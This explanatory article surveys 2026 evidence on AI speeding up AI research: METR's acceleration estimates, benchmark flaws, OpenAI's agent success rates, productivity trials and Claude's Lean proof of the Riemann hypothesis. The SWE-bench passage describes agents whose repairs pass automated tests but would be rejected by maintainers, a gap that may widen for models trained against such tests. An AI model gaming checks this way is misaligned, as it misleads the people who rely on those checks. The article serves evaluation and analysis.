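On the same day, METR published a second report, which reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report had said about automated research. Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic had also become less sure of its own assessment. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based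 tests of research ability had saturated. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's and METR's "twice as fast" claims are easy to confuse. Anthropic compared its research with what the same staff could do without AI, while METR compared the current growth of test scores with their growth in an earlier period. AI could double the speed of research without doubling the growth of scores if the problems had become harder in the meantime. The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed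 to have crossed it already.

### Rival explanations

Catching up with competitors explains the Mythos jump better than it explains the growth in the following months. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, but once it catches up, its growth should fall back to the industry's pace. METR instead found that fast growth continued in models Anthropic finished training in the autumn, months after Mythos had put the company at or near the front.

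An unusually slow earlier period is harder to rule out. The figure of 1.9 is the new rate divided by the old one, so a low old rate inflates it. Anthropic's models improved by 13.6 points a year before the change and 26 after it. With ordinary luck, the earlier rate might have been 17, and the speed-up would then be only 1.5. METR lists low growth between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration. However, 13.6 points a year is close to Epoch's rate for the whole industry since 2024. If the two indexes use comparable scales, Anthropic's models were not improving much more slowly than the industry's.

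More staff and money could also raise the pace without any help from AI. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which can pay for more researchers, training problems and data. However, steady growth in these inputs helps to sustain the old rate of progress. They would explain an acceleration only if they grew faster than before or Anthropic used them better. METR had the staff numbers and still thought that AI accounted for most of the change, but it says it may have underestimated non-AI causes. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't work out for themselves how much each cause contributed.

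The input view gives an idea of how large the change would have to be. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the yearly gain is proportional to ln 15. To make it 1.9 times as large with the same growth in compute, the gain in efficiency would have to satisfy

ln(5 × efficiency gain) = 1.9 × ln 15

The answer is about 34-fold a year in place of threefold. Even a speed-up of 1.3 times would require nearly sevenfold.

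A sudden rise from threefold to 34-fold is hard to believe, even with excellent AI assistants. The relationship between compute and test scores has probably changed as well. Reinforcement learning, for example, may raise scores on mathematics and coding tests by more than the same effective compute would through pretraining. If so, part of the acceleration in AECI reflects a change in what training targets, and we should expect a smaller acceleration in work that the tests don't cover.

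The most serious objection seems to be that AECI covers mostly well-specified tasks. In one task from METR's time-horizon collection, for example, the model has to write code that processes payments and avoids duplicates across time zones and currencies. According to Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, and the full instructions run to 3,000 words. Marcus admires the care that went into the tasks but thinks human working time is a flawed measure of their difficulty. A model that can do this job is plainly useful, but few people at work receive instructions this long and precise, and deciding what the instructions should say is often the harder part.

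METR shares some of this concern. In the German text from uncutnews.ch, it says that its estimate may be too high because the index focuses on checkable tasks, and that it is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader work. It also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The bias could therefore go either way, although the checkability view predicts that it is mostly upward.

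### How tests distort the speed

An index built from individual benchmarks can inherit their faults. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many academic subjects, is a useful example because it came out in early 2025, when the older MMLU test had saturated. According to Understanding AI, the best model scored 13.4% when the exam was released, and about a year later Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%.

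If models keep making gains of exactly that size, and scores follow the S-shaped curve Epoch uses, the next three results would be 81%, 96% and 99%. The gains would be 31, 36, 15 and 3 percentage points. On this test alone, progress would appear to speed up a little and then almost stop, even though the models were improving at a constant rate. The ECI corrects for this as long as it contains enough tests that are neither far too easy nor far too hard for the newest models. When most of its tests saturate together, the estimate depends entirely on small differences near the top of the scale.

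SWE-bench Verified has a different problem. It gives a model a real fault in a public software project and uses automated tests to decide whether the model's repair works. METR's *Notes* records a March 2026 finding by METR that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the passing repairs made by recent AI agents. The scores therefore overstate how useful the agents are, but it is less clear whether they also overstate the pace of improvement. If maintainers would accept half of the passing repairs from every generation of models, a doubled score would still mean twice as many useful repairs. But if the score rises from 40% to 80% while the accepted share falls from 70% to 50%, useful repairs per hundred attempts rise only from 28 to 40, or about 43%. The accepted share may well fall in this way for models that practise against automated tests.

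Changes in test conditions can look like progress even when the model hasn't changed. If a chart compared an old model tested without extended reasoning to a newer one allowed as much as it could use, the effect of the extra reasoning would be counted as progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the practice mathematics examination show how large that effect can be. Better software around the model can also raise its score. Companies know how to get the best from their own models, so they may report higher figures than an outside tester gets with standard software, which would make a trend that moves from outside tests to companies' own results look too steep.

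Replacing flawed test tasks can change the measured pace of improvement. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its collection and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's estimates of AI progress then became much faster, though the models it had already tested had not changed. The revised figures are probably better, but the difference shows how much the earlier estimate depended on a small set of long tasks.

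### OpenAI's prediction errors

The loss figures that OpenAI published on 22 November avoid several of these faults. They measure how well a base model predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code, kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Special software and faulty answer keys can't affect the score, which is nowhere near a known maximum. However, the sample is narrow, and later training data may contain very similar code, which would make newer models look better than they are.

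A METR analysis, summarised in *Novedades*, the Spanish-language version of METR's list of updates, found that the loss had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The earlier period includes the long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the comparison may overstate how much stronger this acceleration is than the doubling at Anthropic.

A longer view makes the fall look less extraordinary. The loss fell by 0.08, from 0.99 to 0.91, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came about a year apart. It fell by another 0.15, to 0.76, over the three and a half years to about the autumn of 2026. That is a little over 0.04 a year, or about half the earlier rate. A drop of a given size is harder to achieve nearer the lowest possible loss. But if that floor is 0.5, for instance, the avoidable error still shrank by a smaller percentage per year after GPT-4 than before it. On this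 measure, the gains in 2026 may have made up for part of a pause rather than taking OpenAI above its old trend.

There is independent evidence that OpenAI had put off larger pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The next step in the series would have needed about 10²⁷ calculations. Josh You of Epoch estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000, and probably more, of the roughly 500,000 processors OpenAI had at the start of that year. The company also needed processors to serve its users and run experiments, and reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the old growth in pretraining. They said so before the steep fall appeared, which makes the explanation more convincing than one fitted to the chart afterwards.

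It is also consistent with OpenAI's view that long-term research and investment in compute were the main causes. AI's help in designing the latest models may have steepened the fall, but the series alone isn't enough to separate that from the effect of bigger computers. METR could at least check Anthropic's training compute before ruling it out.

OpenAI's test scores have not risen noticeably faster to match the steep fall in the loss. The company's internal version of the ECI has risen at close to the industry's pace since August 2025. Better pretraining may simply have taken over from other methods that were giving smaller gains. Its benefits may lie partly in work that the index doesn't measure, or they may appear only after OpenAI has trained the new base models further.

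Losses from several companies on the same data, going back to 2023, would help to separate these possibilities. If only OpenAI's curve were flat and then steep, its postponed training runs would be the likely cause. If companies that had kept expanding their pretraining throughout showed a similar bend, that would be much better evidence that research had become faster. So far the only other figure on OpenAI's data is Microsoft's result for MAI-2, and one result can't show a trend.

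## How much AI helps in real research and other work

Test scores and prediction errors measure how capable models are, but most people care more about how much extra work gets done. AI companies are a good place to measure this, because their staff use the strongest models heavily and any speed-up there helps to build the next ones. In 2026 OpenAI and Google began to publish how often their agents succeed at jobs that researchers give them. Because these jobs were not designed as tests, they come with vague instructions and broken tools, and it is often hard to tell whether the agent succeeded.

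### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more that iXBT gives from the same report.

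| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The weak result for environments matters for the feedback loop because reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of them. The table also fits poorly with the view that AI is good at whatever a computer can check. Agents do worst at code that runs models, even though that code either works or doesn't. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 69% for communication, which is much harder to mark, and 43% for building research infrastructure. However, the two rates aren't directly comparable, because communication tasks may be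 shorter or people may accept mediocre results more readily.

According to its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to review researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and classify the outcome. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If those cases failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

The company also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving the code for running models, and don't improve. If researchers move from an even split to 70% monitoring, the overall success rate still rises from 52% to 63%. Sorting tasks by length doesn't prevent this, since two three-hour tasks can be quite different. The mix could also have shifted towards harder tasks, which would hide some of the models' improvement. OpenAI's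 September data suggest that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

Agents complete more tasks when people guide them. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents wrote. People also supplied nearly all the main ideas behind the Astra models, although Infobae reports that one pretraining researcher credited Codex with key insights while working with it on GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", which someone has to review closely before running it at scale. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep having better ideas than AI for long.

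Demand for agents among OpenAI's researchers has grown quickly. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the top 10% of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent days per day, about 11 times as much as in May, though this doesn't mean that research became 11 times as fast. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown a lot too.

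One of OpenAI's surveys gives a better idea of how much the agents help. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents would do as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report for themselves. The estimate still relies on answers to a hypothetical question, and the true gain would be smaller if teams could lose some colleagues without losing much output.

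### Minutes or hours

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these internal figures contradict the famous charts. According to his *The Real World vs the Graphs*, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Among the models that METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points on the ECI, so a newer model's ECI score can be used to estimate its horizon. Naam calculates that this method predicts roughly six hours at Google and nine at OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times too long. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

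OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. It treats the two-to-four-hour tasks as lasting 2 hours 50 minutes and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as lasting 5 hours 40 minutes, the midpoints if length is counted in doublings. It then draws the curve METR uses for time horizons through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
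| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because he first corrected OpenAI's success rates upwards and this calculation doesn't. The 80% horizons are also sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because they are much shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about six minutes.

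Naam's correction allows for researchers who give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for faults in the agents' tools. It weakens his own case, and nobody knows exactly how large it should be. Its size matters much more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. If a fifth of requests were impossible as written, even a perfect agent could never do better than 80%, however short the tasks were. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, so an 80% success rate is a higher standard on real work than on METR's tasks.

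Another part of the gap comes from who does the task. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a task it rates at 16 minutes could be 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, which is about seven months of progress if horizons double every four months. Contractors who tried METR's own repairs took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so the tenfold figure is reasonable, but this evidence comes from only a handful of tasks.

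METR's human times are uncertain for other reasons too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in these times. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so errors of this kind can explain why benchmark horizons and real ones differ, but not why one should grow faster than the other. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler mentions but couldn't test.

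Naam's most important claim is that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. If benchmark horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would leave real work only about 20 months behind. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The rough calculation supports his claim at 80%, where the horizon barely rose in seven months. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend and within any sensible margin of error.

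Agents at OpenAI therefore seem to have become much better at tasks they used to fail, but only slightly more dependable on short ones. If this continued, a researcher could hand over increasingly ambitious work but would still have to check all of it. However, the evidence comes from one company over a few months, while the mix of tasks was changing. Google has published data for only one period, so we can't tell whether the gap is growing there.

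Naam is right that a time horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can leave an agent alone for that long. METR says much the same about its own chart. His further conclusion that forecasts of rapid progress are badly wrong depends mainly on the 80% trend, the least reliable part of the data.

### Research without an answer key

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the test tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few of the tasks penalise mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

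METR's messiness ratings measure some of this. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to tidier ones. This is evidence against a widening gap, though even the messiest tasks were tidier than most research.

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. This task is especially relevant because designing evaluations is ordinary work at an AI laboratory, but a score of zero can't show whether models are getting closer to doing it well. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these creative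 tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

METR compares AI agents with people on open-ended research using an "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which the agent achieves more improvement for the money than a person would. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons from $0 to $3,300 for six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many weren't very original. People's estimated cost was about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, so the best models were competitive for roughly the first 1% and then fell behind.

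Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. On the company's R&D Automation Index, this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Infobae notes that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran completely without people.

Some of the suddenness of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could come from the definition. If Claude could do 45% of the work in each of many similar tasks in February and 55% in August, the share of those tasks that counted would go from none to all, although Claude had improved only a little. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and they may misjudge what a task requires in the same ways Claude does.

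The index can't be converted directly into a speed-up either. Even if the 26% took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would remain. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled can therefore be right only if Claude also helps a lot with work it doesn't lead, or if something besides AI contributes. Staff accounts to METR support the first explanation.

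### Trials with and without AI

All these company figures count what agents did, but nobody knows what the same people would have done without the agents. A randomised trial can measure the difference, and the best-known one gave a surprising result.

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers brought their own real tasks, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI, according to AI Engineer. METR reported that the developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

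That trial used tools that are now almost two years old, so its 19% figure is weak evidence of how agents affect developers today. The trial also found that people who had just done the work couldn't tell whether AI was saving them time. That finding is less dated, and it is a good reason to doubt surveys in which staff estimate their own gains.

A simple calculation shows how AI can slow down an expert and then, after a moderate improvement, start to help. Suppose that a task takes three hours by hand. Giving it to an agent takes 20 minutes of explanation and 40 minutes of checking, and if the agent fails, the person does the whole task anyway. The person's expected time is then

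60 minutes + (1 − success rate) × 180 minutes

At a success rate of 23%, this comes to 199 minutes, 10% longer than the original three hours. Doubling the success rate to 46% brings it down to 157 minutes, a saving of only 13%. At 80% it is 96 minutes, a little over half the original time. The first two success rates are OpenAI's for tasks of about this length in March and October, but the times for explaining and checking are invented. The calculation also leaves out the useful work that failed attempts often produce, which would increase the saving, and the mistakes that checking misses, which would reduce it.

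Soon after the trial, METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 tasks from two of the projects in it. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to add to the project, because it lacked proper tests or fell short of the project's standards. A maintainer would still have had to fix it.

The amount of code people write is a poor substitute for a trial of how much AI helps them. OpenAI's researchers contribute code faster than they used to, but the company says this is hard to interpret because the link between code and research progress is uncertain.

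The same is true of software made for sale. If AI lets a team write twice as much code, the team may still release only a few more products, because someone has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to try the product. Users also have limited time, so more releases across the industry may mostly divide the same attention among more products.

### From wider use to profits

Few people outside AI companies use agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63% at other organisations and 16.5% among individuals. At those other organisations, only about 17% of active users of the two products used Codex by June 2026, up from almost none in August 2025, so a small number of heavy users generate most of the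 text.

People who use agents have begun to give them longer jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users asked for something that would take a person over an hour. Since August 2025, the number of users who aren't developers had grown 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations, from very low starting points. These figures don't show how often Codex succeeded.

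Even when agents save a lot of time, a company's profits can lag. An employee who finishes an hour early may spend it improving a report that was already good enough, which doesn't change the company's income. If every competitor makes the same saving, customers may get most of it through lower prices. Companies also have to reorganise work before they can use an agent's output, and they pay for that straight away.

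Trust is another obstacle. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record time horizon like Claude Mythos Preview's won't by itself persuade American companies to let AI work on its own. This caution is sensible while nobody can predict which tasks an agent will get wrong. In the three-hour example, raising the success rate from 80% to 95% cuts the person's time from 96 minutes to 69, and even a perfect agent would leave the 60 minutes of explaining and checking. If the agent became so reliable that people stopped checking, the time would fall to about 20 minutes. Companies might therefore see modest gains from several generations of better models, then a much larger gain once people stop checking. The larger gain would come sooner for work where mistakes do little harm, such as drafting an internal summary, than for work like sending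 payments.

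## What solving hard mathematical problems shows

Mathematics is one of the few kinds of difficult work in which a program can already check what an AI system has done, so people don't have to. It also produced the most surprising AI results of 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Some people took this as a sign that superintelligence is close, while others thought it showed only that models had become extremely good at mathematics.

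### How a model looks for a proof

A model working on a hard problem writes out a long chain of reasoning in which it tries small cases, looks for similar known results and gives up on approaches that fail. Developers also run many attempts in parallel. Suppose that a single attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof. If 300 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

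1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Generating many attempts at a proof helps only if someone can find the few good proofs among hundreds of bad ones. Choosing the most common answer works for exam questions, where that answer is often right, but it would probably miss a proof that appears in only three of 300 attempts. A program that reliably rejects bad proofs lets developers run as many attempts as their computing budget allows.

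Real attempts aren't independent, because they come from the same model. If they all lack the same idea, running more of them won't help much. So a system can also divide the problem into smaller claims, called lemmas, and keep the ones it proves for later attempts to build on. Reliable checking is even more important when later work depends on earlier results. In a chain of 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

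### What a Lean check guarantees

The usual checker is Lean, a language in which people or models can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, as Computational Complexity (2026) recounts. Mathematicians later adopted it, sometimes to settle doubts about their own work, as when Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, wanted to convince himself that one of his results was right. Volunteers have built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

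Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement that if a is twice some whole number k, and b is twice some whole number m, then a + b is twice some whole number n. The last three lines prove it by taking n to be k + m. The word "omega" calls a routine that does the remaining arithmetic.

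Lean turns the proof into a chain of elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. A sound kernel will not accept a false theorem, even if the arithmetic routine has a bug or the model wrote a deceptive proof. The kernel could have bugs too, but Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

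The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem means what its author intended. In Mathlib, for example, 1/0 = 0 is provable because the library defines division by zero as 0 by convention. Any claim about all numbers that are both below 3 and above 5 is also easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This is far less work than reading a long proof, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

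### From olympiads to open problems

AI systems first reached the level of the best school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. In July 2025, before Nature published that work in November, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's graders confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions.

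FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 in June, with 43 problems instead of 50. Errors in the original problems may have caused some of the early failures.

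Steady improvement could have produced this apparent leap. On Epoch's S-shaped curve, a model improving at a constant rate would go from 5% to 98% in 14 months, passing through about 22%, 59% and 89%. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which is a reason for some caution about its own models' scores.

That worry doesn't apply to open problems, because nobody knows the answers. The first AI solutions were small and often disputed. In October 2025, according to the Lean FRO, a Lean proof written largely by AI resolved one of the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reported the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt's claim that GPT-5 had solved an open problem on its own, using techniques from an unexpected area of algebraic geometry.

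The results then became much more important. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without one could contain errors. (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release.)

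One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who "never thought I'd see that proved in my lifetime". He also said the proof combined many ideas that people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

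We can't infer from these successes how often models succeed, because companies choose which problems to attempt, how much to spend on them and which results to publish. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing to attempt the most famous problems. When Epoch AI gave models a fixed budget on a set of 68 Erdős problems, the models solved only two. So a model that can solve some very hard problems may still fail on most of the open problems an ordinary mathematician gives it, at least on a typical budget.

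### What Riemann proposed

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer among larger numbers, but irregularly. Mathematicians proved in 1896 that a simple formula gives a good estimate of how many there are below any given number. For example, it gives about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, an error of only about 38,000. Nobody could prove how large the error might become for larger numbers.

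In 1859 Bernhard Riemann had connected the error to a function now called the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum makes sense when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to almost all complex numbers. A complex number has two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, and Riemann proposed that these all lie on the vertical line where the first part of the number (its real part) is 1/2.

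Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for trillions of zeros by 2021. But a single exception would make the hypothesis false, so no number of examples could prove it.

The line matters because the real parts of the zeros control the size of the error. If they are all 1/2, the error in counting primes up to a number x has, very roughly, at most half as many digits as x. A zero with a real part of 0.9 would allow errors with about 90% as many digits. The mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld worked out an exact limit in 1976. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for x above about 2,700 the error is less than

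√x × ln x / (8π)

For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the number of primes. The true error is much smaller, but the limit also holds for numbers so large that no computer could count the primes below them. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis gives a weaker guarantee, because it only rules out zeros with real parts above some fixed number less than 1.

### What Alpöge and Claude did

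On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist on its staff, posted a four-page note on his website and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and he had been planning for the problem since he was a student. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

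Alpöge says he chose the general approach and steered the work towards a simpler setting he already understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

The approach borrows from a version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved long ago, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof limits how many points of a certain kind there can be by using a polynomial that is zero several times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 10 times over at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros, which is one reason the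 method had never worked for the original hypothesis.

Claude's main contribution was a substitute for this repetition. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) describes it as a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". According to a timeline that he says Claude compiled, they tried a determinant based on the older method on 6 October and had the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. This final stage took about six weeks, but Alpöge brought many years of thought to it.

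Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the core argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a simple case of such a conflict, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but lies between −999 and 999 has to be zero.

### How others checked it

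Nobody could read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean and Mathlib communities checked it by computer. In a joint statement published the next day, they expressed "full confidence" that it is correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the statement in full.

They first had to settle whether Alpöge had proved the right statement. David Loeffler, Michael Stoll and others had already put the hypothesis into Mathlib, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. It takes only a few lines:

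```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input. Specialists in Lean and number theory had examined this definition before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

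Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted that export. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so any malicious instructions hidden in the original code could not have affected them.

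A human referee could hardly have matched this. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) counts 175,187 modules in the library. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that none did would be only about 17%. The article reports that the tools also matched all five of the library's main theorems to their intended statements. These include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider families.

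By 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to about 76,000. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives 113,000 lines for the compact version, but that figure includes comments and blank lines. A more readable version is several times longer. The shortened proof also passed independent checks.

Claude could do this even though programmers complain that models write bloated code and are bad at simplifying it. A shorter proof is easy to recognise, because a computer can count the lines and Lean can confirm after every cut that the theorem still holds. There is no such test for explaining a proof well, and progress there has been slower. Two accounts in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, appeared within days, but AI did much of the writing and no independent mathematician has reviewed either in full. International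 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that in December no academic journal had yet published a complete, readable account.

The method may also work for another family of zeta functions, an extension that the company Axiom Math announced on 29 November. The extension has not yet been independently confirmed, because its Lean proof assumes three outside results and someone still has to check that these match the published theorems.

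### A human rival and an undecided prize

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost twelve years without AI. Masullo was aiming at a wider family of functions than Alpöge. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months, and they had expected to spend another year on it. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Conrad feared silence would reinforce the belief that human creativity needs AI.

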